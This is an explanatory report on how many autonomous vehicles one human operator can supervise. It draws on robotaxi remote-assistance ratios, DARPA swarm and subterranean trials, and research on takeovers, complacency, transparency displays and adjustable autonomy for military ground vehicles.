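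Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, had a backlog of requests for remote help on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Its driverless cars can treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm. Waymo said afterwards that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. It had ample staff for an ordinary day, but not for the spike in requests when hundreds of cars met the same problem at once, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

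A commander can reduce the bunching by sending vehicles at intervals or by different routes. The operator can also deal with a shared problem once, for example by drawing one detour around the tree for the whole convoy. But a mission still needs enough operators for its busiest ten minutes, not only for its average workload.

### Testing the formula

Crandall and colleagues tested whether measurements from people handling one robot at a time could predict how well a person would manage a team of robots. Their first experiment measured how quickly a robot's performance declines without attention. Forty students with no experience of the robots guided simulated versions through mazes. The researchers measured how fast each robot approached its goal, as a share of the fastest possible rate. After attending to one robot, participants had to guide a second robot or do two-digit sums for a set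 time, between 5 and 60 seconds, before returning to the first.

Some participants steered the robot with a joystick while it avoided obstacles, some told it which way to turn at the next junction, and others gave it a series of waypoints. After 30 seconds without attention, robots with waypoints were still working at about 40 percent of capacity, while the others had stopped or nearly stopped. Neglected robots returned to full performance fastest under joystick control. But they needed almost constant attention in that mode to average even 30 percent of capacity.

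The team repeated part of the experiment with a real robot in a condemned building, using eight experienced students who played Tetris between turns. Performance again declined less under neglect with waypoints, but junction-by-junction instructions now produced better performance while the operator was attending. The real robot could not determine its position precisely, so it sometimes put the operator's waypoints in the wrong place. A supply UGV has the same weakness when jamming disturbs its satellite navigation, so neglect times measured in a simulator may be too long for the real vehicle.

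In the last experiment, 13 people searched unknown simulated worlds for goals. They either gave instructions junction by junction or used a more automated method, in which they chose a region for software to explore. The researchers used these results to predict how long a person with three robots would take to collect nine goals with each mix of the two methods. Another 24 people then did the task.

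The predictions were close in simple worlds. In complex ones, people finished much sooner than predicted when two or three of their robots needed instructions at each junction. They parked the robots in different parts of the world and attended only to those near a goal. The formula assumes that each robot has its own job, but in this experiment any robot could collect any goal. Where the predictions were far off, the model also predicted that a third robot would add nothing, which was a fair sign that the operator had too many robots.

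The model ranked the mixes of control methods in almost the right order even where its predicted times were wrong, so a designer could use it to choose between two ways of running three robots. It is weaker evidence for exactly how many vehicles one person can supervise in a real operation. The measurements came from five-minute sessions, which were too short for the operators to become tired or bored.

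### One commander and a hundred vehicles

The best-known evidence that one person can supervise very large numbers of vehicles comes from DARPA's Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) programme, which tested swarms of small ground robots and drones in mock towns. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer yes, based on the programme's final exercise at Fort Campbell in November 2021.

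The commander wore a virtual reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town, and could not see the actual vehicles. The team had written a plan in phases before the mission, and the commander decided when to start each phase, which buildings to search and where to send more vehicles as information came in. A typical order was to survey a building. The software then picked suitable vehicles nearby, and each vehicle planned its route and avoided obstacles. Drones flew back by themselves when their batteries ran low. Ground robots that finished a task stayed in place until they got another.

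A commander who sends ten drones to a building as a group spends a tenth as much time on each as one who instructs them individually. The fan-out formula therefore applies better to groups than to single vehicles. If each group could run unattended for 10 minutes and then needed 2 minutes of attention, one person could handle six groups, or 60 vehicles in groups of ten and 120 in groups of twenty.

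On the main days of data collection, each swarm had more than 100 vehicles, of which between 81 and 93 were physical and the rest were simulated. Most of the vehicles were drones. On 17 November, for instance, one swarm had 71 physical drones and 10 ground robots. The largest swarm of the exercise, with 140 physical vehicles and 60 simulated ones, had two commanders working together.

Overload was brief, according to the published estimates. The researchers' software estimated workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise. Workload was above the overload threshold in 3.2 percent of 12,181 estimates, or about 32 minutes out of 17 hours. Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* quotes Adams as saying that the threshold was crossed often, "but just for a few minutes at a time".

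The 3.2 percent figure is less reliable than it looks because some of the data behind it were not measured. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers did not measure visual workload, although the job consisted largely of looking at a display. Instead, they used average values from a model of a different task, supervising a simulated aircraft. Averages don't capture the moments when operators had the most to look at, so the true share of overload may well have been higher. The noise meter also failed during every shift, and the researchers replaced the missing readings with random values based on the valid ones.

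Both commanders had helped to develop the system, had worked on the project since 2017 and used the interface for three to eight hours a week, so they were far from typical soldiers. Their shifts lasted between one and three and a half hours. On a scale up to 100, their average self-rated fatigue ranged from 18 on one short simulated shift to 52 on two field shifts of three hours or more. The trial shows that two experts could do the job for a few hours, but it provides little evidence of how a newly trained soldier would perform overnight.

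The commander also had help from other team members, who ran the software that passed on orders, watched for safety in the field and changed drone batteries, which lasted only 10 to 20 minutes. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes an OFFSET team with five separate roles: a commander, a swarm operator, an engineer who monitored and maintained the swarm's health, a field operations officer and field support staff. That team's commander planned the mission and followed its progress, while the swarm operator gave the vehicles their orders.

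Failures also mattered less in the swarm. The targets were printed markers, and although DARPA's scenario disabled many vehicles before they got far into the town, the commander could send others, and the disabled ones returned on their own. Someone supervising six UGVs carrying wounded soldiers could not treat any vehicle as expendable.

### Robots underground and in the field

The DARPA Subterranean Challenge involved fewer robots but harder driving. In the final, held in a Kentucky cavern in September 2021, teams had an hour to find 40 objects, such as backpacks and mannequins representing survivors, in tunnels, caves and a mock underground station. The rules allowed only one person per team to direct the robots and see their data.

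Rock often blocked the radio signal, so the robots had to explore, map and choose their footing by themselves. The supervisor decided when to send each robot in and which areas to search first, and judged whether a detection was a real object before reporting it. A report scored only if it placed the object within five metres of its true position, and teams could submit only a limited number of reports.

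The winning team, CERBERUS, used four walking robots in its prize run and scored 23 points, one for each object. An Australian team also scored 23 but lost on a tiebreak. One person can evidently direct several ground robots in difficult terrain for an hour if the robots don't need continuous supervision. The best teams missed 17 of the 40 objects, which was acceptable performance in this competition. A search for mines would need a much stricter standard, which would shorten the neglect time because the operator would have to check the robots' work more often.

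The European Union's iMUGS project, led by the Estonian manufacturer Milrem Robotics, aimed for a similar division of work with military UGVs. In its resupply concept, an operator would assign the task and the vehicles would drive the route. The partners held demonstrations in several countries. Their public announcements describe what the vehicles could do, but not how often they stopped or how long the operator spent on each stop. Nobody can calculate fan-out from the trials without those two figures.

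The 13 soldiers in the US Army Research Laboratory's 2026 simulation adapted quickly and developed effective ways of coordinating, according to Military Times. But the article does not explain which decisions each soldier made or how much the two robotic combat vehicles did by themselves, so the ratio of vehicles to soldiers is a poor measure of how many vehicles one person can supervise.

### Robotaxis

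Robotaxi companies have the highest ratios of vehicles to people in daily use. Waymo told US Senator Edward Markey in a February 2026 letter that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. If the assistants were busy 70 percent of the time, each car would need about one minute of help an hour, compared with ten minutes for the UGV in the worked example. The figure per moving car would be somewhat higher, because part of the fleet is always parked or charging.

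Kyle Vogt, the chief executive of General Motors' former robotaxi company, Cruise, said in November 2023 that its cars were receiving remote assistance 2 to 4 percent of the time. At 3 percent, one assistant working without a pause could in theory serve 33 cars. Cruise said it had one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, which at that rate would have kept each assistant busy 45 to 60 percent of the time. The remaining time was a reserve for when several cars called at once.

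These assistants do a narrower job than the Tempe operator, who was supposed to notice hazards that the car had missed. A Waymo car sends a request when its software is uncertain, for instance about whether a lane is closed. The assistant answers or suggests a path, and the car keeps control of the driving. Nobody watches the other 42 cars for things their software has missed. A company can work this way only if its cars are safe enough without someone watching them.

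That is much easier to achieve on mapped city streets with mobile coverage. A UGV on a shelled farm track would encounter unfamiliar situations far more often.

A stopped robotaxi can also usually wait a minute for help and then resume its trip, with no harm beyond an annoyed passenger and perhaps a blocked lane. A UGV that stops within view of an enemy drone may be destroyed before its operator responds. UGV operators therefore need more spare time, so each can supervise fewer vehicles.

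Size also helps the companies, because a larger team can share incoming questions. A Waymo car needs only one of the company's 70 assistants to be free. In the queueing example above, with one operator for four vehicles, each stopped vehicle waited 1.3 minutes on average. If two operators share eight vehicles, the wait falls to 0.6 minutes, even though there are still four vehicles per person. UGV crews could also pool their work, but an operator who takes over an unfamiliar vehicle first has to learn where it is and what it has just passed, which could use up the time saved.

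### Equal ratios, different work

Two operators with the same fan-out can have very different jobs. A neglect time of 10 seconds and an interaction time of 2 seconds give a fan-out of six vehicles, and so do times of 10 minutes and 2 minutes. If refocusing after each switch adds two seconds, the first operator's fan-out drops to 10 ÷ 4 + 1 = 3.5, while the second's is still 5.9. The first operator would also have to switch vehicles every few seconds for the whole shift, which few people could keep up for long.

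The number of vehicles per person depends on which staff are counted. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that the US Army had planned one control vehicle with five soldiers for every two robotic combat vehicles. The five were a driver and two pairs, with each pair operating one robot. That is one robot per pair, or 0.4 per soldier. Cruise's ratio varies even more. Shortly before the company gave its figure of 15 to 20 cars per assistant, the New York Times reported that it employed about 1.5 operations workers for every car.

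The number of vehicles can be just as ambiguous. In DARPA's October 2026 trial at Fort Knox, three of the four ground vehicles each carried a drone, according to Tom's Hardware, so someone supervising them all could count either four vehicles or seven.

Fan-out also changes during a mission. If craters cut the example vehicle's neglect time from 10 minutes to 3, fan-out falls from 6 to 2.5. An operator who was comfortable with four vehicles on the open track would need 160 percent of the available time if all four reached the craters together. The crew would have to hold some vehicles back or hand two to another operator.

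Such changes may affect the operator in ways the formula does not include. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 online volunteers seven-second clips of up to 24 coloured drones crossing a map. In each clip one drone vanished, and the volunteers had to name its colour and rate their workload. They tended to rate the same number of drones as harder work if the previous clip had slightly more drones than if it had the same number, and as equally easy or easier if it had slightly fewer. When the number changed by eight or more, these differences faded, but accuracy tended to fall after an increase and rise after a decrease.

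The effects were modest, and spotting a missing dot is very different from directing a vehicle around a crater. Hunt and colleagues note that software can do most such monitoring and that operators would spend more of their time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems. Still, the results suggest two precautions for a crew that loses vehicles or takes over somebody else's. An operator who has just lost one of five vehicles may not feel relief straight away, so that is a poor time to give them another job. If an operator has to take on four more vehicles, it is probably safer to hand them over one at a time, a few minutes apart.

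## Does more automation leave the operator unready to take over?

The fan-out formula assumes that an operator who turns to a vehicle in trouble can fix the problem in the usual interaction time. The operator may need longer if the vehicle has been driving itself for the past hour. People who have been watching automation tend to take over more slowly and less well than people who have been doing the task themselves. Researchers call this the **out-of-the-loop problem**.

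### How an operator loses the thread

Suppose the UGV on the hypothetical supply run has driven itself for six of its eight kilometres when it slides into a rut, while its software still reports normal progress. The operator's difficulties would have started long before the slide.

An operator who is steering has to predict what the vehicle will do at each bend and compare the prediction with the result. Watching takes much less thought, because the operator only has to recognise that the track looks ordinary. After an hour without a fault, checking the tilt gauge or the map rarely reveals anything new, so the operator does it less often. Their picture of the scene then goes out of date. For example, they may still think the ground is firm and the satellite position is good after rain has softened the verge and the position has drifted.

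When the vehicle stops moving, the operator has to notice, then work out where it is and what task it was performing before acting. An operator who acts without working this out may apply more power and dig the tracks in deeper.

In a presentation on aviation, Endsley separates detecting that a system has failed from understanding what state it is in. Operators can misunderstand the state even when nothing has broken. One of her examples is an Airbus A320 that crashed on its approach to Strasbourg in 1992. The crew may have set a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees. A UGV operator could make a similar mistake by assuming that the vehicle will stop for obstacles when somebody has switched obstacle stopping off.

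Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, looked for the cause. Their participants chose routes in a simulated car-navigation task, with varying amounts of help from an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to a problem. At the lower levels of automation it only gave advice, and at the highest it made the choice itself. When the expert system failed, people who had lost situation awareness took longer to decide. They had taken in the facts on the screen about as well as the others, but understood less of what they meant. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing of information. People lost less awareness when they kept more control over the decisions.

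Choosing a route on a screen is much less urgent than regaining control of a sliding vehicle, so the experiment is weak evidence of how long a UGV operator would need. Driving studies are better evidence. In a 2014 simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers who resumed control from an automated car could take up to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. A UGV moving at 8 km/h would cover 89 metres in that time. If it can stop and wait safely, the operator can use the 40 seconds to look around before touching the controls.

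Practice helps as well. Bo Zhang and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies of drivers taking over from automation and found that people responded faster if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment, and more slowly if they were holding a phone or tablet.

### Complacency and automation bias

**Complacency** is failing to check automation often enough. **Automation bias** is following its wrong advice even when other information contradicts it. A complacent operator isn't watching the camera feed when the vehicle drives towards a mine that its software has missed. An operator with automation bias sees a suspicious mound on the feed but sends the vehicle on because the software has labelled the spot "clear".

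In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh showed that operators can become complacent about automation. Their participants flew a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while automation monitored the engine gauges and corrected most faults. Participants caught only about 33 percent of the faults the automation missed when its reliability was constant, compared with about 82 percent when its reliability varied. People who had only the gauges to watch did not have this difficulty, which suggests that complacency is partly a decision about where to direct limited attention.

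An operator with five vehicles should look least often at the one that has been most reliable. They are complacent only if they look less often than its record and the harm a missed fault could cause justify. Neville Moray argued that a missed fault does not prove complacency, because even a person who checks at the best possible rate will miss some faults.

In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick used a simple simulated flight to test how people respond when a computer aid makes mistakes. Some of their student volunteers had an aid that prompted them when something needed a response. When the aid failed to flag a real event, 59 percent of responses were correct, compared with 97 percent among people without the aid. When the aid gave an instruction that conflicted with the gauges, people followed it about 65 percent of the time, although the experimenters had told them that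 the gauges were always right.

A complacent operator needs a reason to look, such as the inserted mine pictures described earlier. These do little for an operator who looks but then defers to the software's label. Asking for the operator's own judgement before showing the label may help more, but it takes time and reduces the labour savings the software was meant to provide.

### Where along the scale the losses grow

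In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined 18 experiments, from fields such as aviation and process control, that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They divided the work into the four stages of Parasuraman's scheme, from gathering information to acting, and counted a system as more automated if it did more of a given stage or also took on a later one.

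For each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and calculated how well that order matched the order of the results. Their measure, Kendall's tau, compares the conditions two at a time. Leaving ties aside, it is the share of pairs in which more automation went with a higher score, minus the share in which it went with a lower one. The averages were:

| Measure | Average tau | With more automation |
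|---|---|---|
| Main task, automation working | 0.51 | Better |
| Other tasks, automation working | 0.29 | Better |
| Workload | −0.24 | Lower, but not reliably |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | Worse |
| Main task after automation failed | −0.34 | Worse |

A tau of 0.51 means that the more automated condition did better in about three of every four pairs. After a failure, it did worse in about two of every three. Onnasch and colleagues call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because the taller a tree is, the further it falls.

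The losses were most likely when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. On the supply run, an operator whose software only marks a ditch and estimates its width still has to think about the route. If the software also picks the detour, the operator may not have considered alternatives when the detour turns out to be a bog. But a self-driving UGV has to choose its own path. Designers can't leave that choice to the operator without giving up most of the labour saving, so in practice they have to limit the losses that come with automating it.

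Tau measures how consistently results follow an order, so these averages don't show how much worse people performed. Only about half of the experiments measured performance after a failure, and their results ranged from a perfect reverse order to no relationship. The result for situation awareness barely reached statistical significance in a one-sided test.

One of the 18 experiments puts the boundary elsewhere, between choosing an action and carrying it out. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, gave 30 people a fast-changing control task at several levels of automation. Automating the choice between options slightly improved performance and was associated with lower workload and better situation awareness. People had the most trouble recovering from a failure when the computer had also been carrying out the actions.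 A UGV operator in that position would know which detour to take but would be out of practice at driving it.

*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014), an experiment in a simulated cockpit, supports leaving the decision to a person. Under partial automation, the computer located and identified the target and the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. Pilots responded faster on a separate monitoring task under this arrangement than under full automation. The Fort Knox trial divided the work in much the same way. Judging targets may have kept its operators alert, but it gave them no practice in driving.

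Some researchers doubt that such findings apply to complicated workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study process control, argue that large technological systems are too unpredictable to deduce an operator's performance from laboratory results, including those of the 18 experiments. In 2020 they reported that the expected trade-off did not appear when professional operators worked in a realistic nuclear plant simulator. Replying to related criticism from David Kaber, Wickens (2017) argued in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* that designers can still use the model if they simplify some parts of it and elaborate others.

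A UGV crew falls somewhere between the two settings, because the driving is simpler than running a reactor but the terrain and the enemy are less predictable than a laboratory task. The meta-analysis is a good reason to test how well operators take over before fielding a more automated vehicle, but it doesn't show which level of automation a designer should choose.

### Experiments with ground robots

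*The Effects of Level of Autonomy on Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-Robot Control* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2013) tested three levels of help from RoboLeader, the software agent described earlier. Thirty people, with an average age of 25, each commanded a simulated convoy of a crewed vehicle, a UGV and a drone through a town. Their tasks were to keep the vehicles the right distance apart, change the route when a road was blocked or dangerous, and search camera views all around their own vehicle for armed people. In the manual condition they had no help. At the middle level RoboLeader kept the spacing, and at the highest level it also proposed new routes and carried them out if the participant approved.

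Participants found 55 percent of the targets without help with routes, 65 percent at the middle level of help and 64 percent at the highest. The workload they rated on the 100-point NASA-TLX fell from 69 to 55 to 47 as help increased.

The effect of automation varied with participants' scores on a test of spatial orientation, which measures how well someone can work out directions from an imagined position. Those with lower scores found more targets with each increase in automation. Those with higher scores did best at the middle level, and at the highest level they did only about as well as the lower scorers. Wright and colleagues suggest that the higher scorers lost interest when the software did too much.

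This explanation is plausible, but the result is fragile. It comes from two groups of 15, and a second test of spatial ability, in which people compared rotated cubes, showed no such pattern. The report also concludes that people who rated themselves good at controlling their attention benefited from more automation, while the others did not. That conclusion rests mainly on a difference in pupil size that fell just short of statistical significance, and the two attention groups did not differ in reported workload.

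The experiment is also weaker evidence about takeovers than its labels suggest, because even the "fully autonomous" level needed approval for each route, and the report describes no failure that anyone had to recover from. The experiment supports trying different levels of help with different operators, but not choosing soldiers by a test of spatial ability.

*Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Andersson and Othman, 2026), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, examines what happens when a UGV asks for a decision. The 33 participants watched videos of a supply vehicle, with a corner of the screen showing the view from a drone flying about ten seconds ahead. The UGV stopped where a truck or a pile of logs might block the road. In one mission of about ten minutes, it then continued by itself. In the other, it asked whether to continue or hand over control.

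The requests for help raised felt responsibility from 2.9 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale, just below the midpoint. Mental demand hardly changed, at 6.5 without requests and 6.3 with them on a 20-point scale. But participants rated the system as less reliable when it requested help, even though it faced the same situations. A commander who judges vehicles by operators' opinions could therefore end up preferring one that never requests help.

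In half of the cases the thesis analyses, the drone had shown an obstacle that was gone when the UGV arrived. Participants chose to take over in 32 percent of those cases, compared with 8 percent when the drone and UGV views agreed. The road ahead of the UGV was clear each time, so they could have let it continue. Some may have given too much weight to the drone's outdated view, and others may have just been cautious.

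The workload result is less reassuring than it seems because the video ended when participants chose to take over, so nobody had to drive. Participants had no other work, the missions were short, and wrong choices had no consequences. They were a convenience sample of mostly young people, including some of the researchers' acquaintances. The researchers did not record participants' education but expected that most had been to university. Because of a production error, the old drone picture also appeared several seconds before most of the requests, which gave participants extra time to decide.

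Research on cars doesn't settle the question either. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, report that earlier studies disagree on whether partial automation changes drivers' workload or how much they look away from the road.

### What operators added to search robots

The simulation results can be checked against trials with real robots. For *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) worked with the Australian team that came second in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge. The comparison uses 12 missions, in which three or four ground robots had 30 minutes to find 16 objects on an outdoor course. The 16 missions mentioned in the paper's title also include four earlier cave runs that the researchers analysed afterwards.

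Two expert operators took part, each with about 100 runs of experience. In six missions, they could redirect or drive the robots at any time. In the other six, they could not intervene but still checked the robots' detections before submitting them. Safety staff with an emergency stop followed every robot.

| Six missions each | Operator could intervene | Robots alone |
|---|---|---|
| Objects found, out of 96 | 90 | 81 |
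| Ground covered | 17,714 m² | 15,937 m² |
| Average time to first detection | 2 min 24 s | 3 min 2 s |
| Safety stops and falls | 2 | 3 |

The operators helped only a little. Some of the gain in ground covered came from an operator getting the robots through a narrow gap that held them up when they were alone. Five safety events in total are far too few to show that either arrangement was safer.

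The robots spent 70 percent of the time in the assisted missions driving themselves while following an operator's priorities, such as an area to search first. The operators took direct control for only about two minutes per mission. Setting priorities may be a good way to keep operators involved, because deciding where to search next requires an up-to-date picture of the scene. However, the operators reported more mental demand and took longer to review the robots' detections when they could intervene. Part of that delay may be due to the order of the runs, since each operator did the assisted run first and already knew the course when the robots ran it alone.

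After watching the robots work alone, both operators said they trusted them more and would intervene less. Intervening less may be good judgement. One operator recalled an earlier cave run in which operators who lacked confidence in the software took control, then rolled the robots over and damaged them. But a run of successes also teaches people to stop checking. We can't distinguish the two explanations from these missions, because none tested whether an operator who had been leaving the robots alone could rescue one that suddenly needed help.

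### When better automation does less harm

In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), Endsley argues that the more reliable automation becomes, the less likely its supervisors are to have the information they need to take over when it fails. She calls this the automation conundrum. The usual reply is that more reliable automation fails less often, so it may cause less harm overall even if people handle the remaining failures badly.

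Both can be true, because the two claims are about different quantities. Endsley's is about the chance of a successful takeover after a failure, while the reply is about the total:

expected harm = failures needing a takeover × share of takeovers that fail × harm from each failed takeover.

Take 1,000 supply runs, with invented numbers, and suppose that each failed takeover costs one vehicle:

| Vehicle | Failures needing a takeover | Takeovers that fail | Vehicles lost |
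|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 200 | 20% | 40 |
| Somewhat better | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| Much better | 20 | 60% | 12 |
| Much better, no takeover ever succeeds | 20 | 100% | 20 |

The somewhat better vehicle fails half as often as the basic one, but the unit loses 50 percent more vehicles because its operators are no longer ready to take over. With the much better vehicle, operators are just as unready, but losses fall by 70 percent.

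In this example, the share of failed takeovers triples, so the upgrade saves vehicles only if the number of failures falls to less than a third of the original figure, or below 67. A vehicle with fewer than 40 failures in 1,000 runs does better than the basic one even if every takeover fails.

The result changes if the remaining failures are worse than the old ones. Better software may eliminate the easy cases, such as a shallow ditch, and leave those in which the vehicle drives into a minefield without detecting the danger. If each failed takeover does four times as much harm as before, the much better vehicle's 12 losses count as 48, and the basic vehicle is preferable again. Failures could also become more harmful if units start to trust the better vehicle with wounded soldiers.

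More reliable vehicles also tend to do more work. If a unit uses them to make five times as many runs, it loses 60 vehicles instead of 40, although its losses per delivery are still 70 percent lower. Losses per delivery are the fairer measure if soldiers would otherwise carry the extra loads on foot, but total losses matter more if the extra runs aren't needed.

No published trial reports the share of UGV takeovers that succeed, so we don't yet know which row of the table describes a real vehicle. An army could measure this by causing failures without warning during exercises, after quiet periods of different lengths, and recording how often operators take over in time. The most dangerous vehicle is probably one that is reliable enough for people to stop watching it but still depends on them to prevent harm, as the Uber test car in Tempe did.

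### Displays that explain the robot

A display can shorten a takeover by showing what the robot plans to do, why, and the software's confidence level, so that the operator has less to work out. On the supply run, it might show a line over the camera picture marking the intended path, a note that the vehicle is turning left because the verge looks soft, and a warning that its estimated position could be off by eight metres.

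The operators in the search missions often wanted this kind of information. Robinson and colleagues report that operators couldn't always tell what the robots were trying to do, even when the robots were doing well. Robots sometimes got stuck in open areas because their software treated the open ground as a huge unexplored space. An operator who could see why a robot was stuck could send it elsewhere at once. An alarm would have been more useful than an explanation to one operator, who had no way of knowing about a motor fault until he checked the robot and saw that it hadn't moved.

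Joseph Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, tested explanations directly. A software agent offered participants two plans for a team of unmanned vehicles, and its first choice was wrong in three of eight missions. Participants judged the plans more accurately when the display added the agent's reasons, and more accurately still when it also added predictions and uncertainty. They did not take longer or report more workload. However, they chose between plans at the start of a mission, when they had time to read.

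More explanation doesn't always help operators reject an agent's bad advice. Wright, Chen, Barnes and Hancock (2016) reported experiments in which participants were less likely to accept a bad route when the RoboLeader agent gave its reason for recommending it. When the agent also displayed how old its information was, acceptance of bad routes rose again. Wright and colleagues thought the extra detail was ambiguous, and that people who couldn't interpret it followed the agent's advice.

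The closest evidence on takeovers comes from a car simulator. Tove Helldin and colleagues (2013) had 59 Swedish drivers travel through snow in an automated car. Some had a display that continuously showed how well the car could cope. These drivers took control faster when necessary than those without the display, although they spent more time looking away from the road. They also trusted the car less. The display apparently helped them judge when they could look away, and a UGV operator with other work needs to make the same judgment.

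This works only if the stated confidence is accurate. When a vehicle reports 90 percent confidence in a path, the path should prove passable about nine times in ten. Software is least likely to meet that standard on ground unlike anything in its training data, where an operator needs the warning most. A display also cannot reveal a mistake that the software hasn't detected. The UGV that slid into a rut while reporting normal progress would show a sensible plan and high confidence. The operator therefore needs evidence that doesn't depend on the software's conclusions, such as the plain camera picture, the tilt gauge, or a comparison of track rotation with distance traveled.

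Andersson and Othman recommend showing the system's confidence, the width of the path the wheels will take, and the age of any drone picture. They have not tested these displays, but their experiment gives a good reason to show the picture's age. Several participants were unsure when the old drone picture had been taken, and two thought the drone was following the UGV instead of flying ahead. Wright's results suggest that a bare time stamp could also confuse people. A label such as "Taken 12 minutes ago, before the shelling" would be easier to act on than a clock reading.

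The amount of explanation should also depend on how much time the operator has. While the vehicle is moving, the operator may have time only for a glance, so the display should show just the path and one warning, then show the reasons once the vehicle has stopped. If the operator has to take over while the vehicle is moving, the most useful things to show are probably where it is, what it was about to do and what has changed since the operator last looked.

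## How can the degree of autonomy change during a mission?

A takeover changes how the operator and vehicle divide the work, and a mission may require several such changes. On the hypothetical supply run, the operator might let the software drive along the open track, steer by hand around the fallen tree, and return control to the software when the radio gets busy. Engineers call any design that allows such changes during a mission **adjustable autonomy**, or variable autonomy.

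In **adaptable automation**, the operator changes the level of automation. In **adaptive automation**, the system does. In a **mixed-initiative** design, either of them can, and each may override the other. On a supply run, the three might work like this:

| | Adaptable | Adaptive | Mixed initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for the change | What the operator notices | Mission events, the operator's results or the vehicle's condition | All of these |
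| Typical trigger | The operator wants to answer the radio | The operator has missed several radio calls | Either one |
| What changes hands | Any task the operator chooses, such as steering | A task that the designer chose in advance | Usually steering, in both directions |
| How the operator learns of it | By making the change | From a message, sound or voice | From an alert, if the software made the change |

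*Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes a trade-off between adaptable designs, in which the operator changes the level of autonomy, and adaptive designs, in which software changes it. Operators can predict changes that they make themselves, but deciding when to make them is extra work, and the operator who most needs help has the least attention to spare for requesting it. Software can take over that decision, but it is harder to predict.

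Operators can decide before the mission when the vehicle's autonomy should change. The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, an aid for US Army helicopter crews that passed simulator and flight tests, let crews specify in advance when automation should take on a task. A UGV operator could similarly specify that the vehicle should steer itself whenever the communication link drops for more than two seconds.

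The operator can also take over only part of the driving. In *MOSAIC* (2026), a control system for a mixed team of robots, the robots work by themselves where possible and drop to a lower level of autonomy when they need a person. The operator can then drive a robot directly, give it a position to move to, or show it where to take a measurement. At the fallen tree, the operator could similarly mark the side on which the vehicle should pass and leave the steering to the software.

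Handing decisions to automation is riskier than handing over the analysis of information, as Onnasch and colleagues' comparison suggested. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo cite an experiment by Ericka Rovira and colleagues in which an aid recommended matches between friendly units and enemy targets. The aid made people faster, but their accuracy fell sharply when its advice was wrong. An aid that only listed the relevant facts did not have this drawback.

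### What can trigger a change

The simplest trigger for changing autonomy is an event, such as losing the link, reaching the edge of a mined area or detecting a drone. Planners can write these triggers into the mission, so the operator knows what to expect. But the triggers work only for events that the planners foresaw, and they don't depend on whether the particular operator needs help.

Automation that is triggered by events can still be better than automation that is always on. In 1997 Brian Hilburn and colleagues gave military air traffic controllers an aid that planned aircraft descents. Pupil and heart rate measurements indicated less workload when the aid came on only in heavy traffic than when it was always on.

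Software can also adjust a vehicle's autonomy according to the operator's measured performance, such as how many radio calls they answer in time. This accounts for differences between operators and for one operator having a bad hour. However, the software needs several results before it can judge performance, and Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo estimate that this causes a lag of anywhere from tens of seconds to many minutes. A special test task would produce results faster but would give a busy operator one more thing to do, so it is better to score tasks that are already part of the job. Bodily signals such as heart rate could reveal changes sooner, but they have other problems.

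### The vehicle's own vital signs

Hospital staff combine a patient's pulse, temperature, blood pressure and other signs into a score that shows who needs attention first. Ramesh, Stolkin and Chiou (2022), in *Robot Vitals and Robot Health*, did the same for a wheeled robot, using five signs:

- whether the robot is getting closer to its goal
- sudden vertical jolts
- a growing disagreement between two estimates of its position, which happens when the wheels spin but the robot is stuck
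- a speed close to zero or above the maximum
- noise in the laser readings

The software turns each sign into a number between 0 and 1 that stands for the probability that the robot is in difficulty. If the robot has been stationary for *t* seconds, for instance, the number is

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−1.5(*t* − 2.5))).

This gives 0.10 after 1 second, 0.50 after 2.5 seconds and 0.90 after 4 seconds, so a short pause to plan a turn has little effect. The software then combines the five numbers into a single *p* and sums *p* log *p* over time to get a robot health score, where lower means worse health.

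In simulation, with 15 trials per condition and varying amounts of rough ground and laser noise, journeys tended to be longer when the robot's average health was lower (a rank correlation of −0.93). In 42 trials with a real robot, the correlation was −0.77. The real robot failed to finish five times, and its health dropped below −1.4 when it got stuck. Ramesh and colleagues therefore suggest that a robot could call for an operator when its health falls below a simple threshold, but they did not test this.

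These correlations are less impressive than they look, because the two measures are bound to agree to some extent. A robot that stands still gets a poor health score and also takes longer to arrive. The formula would also give a robot that was certainly in difficulty the same score as one with no problem, because *p* log *p* is lowest when *p* is about 0.37 and returns to zero when *p* reaches 1. A score that keeps falling as *p* rises would be a safer trigger.

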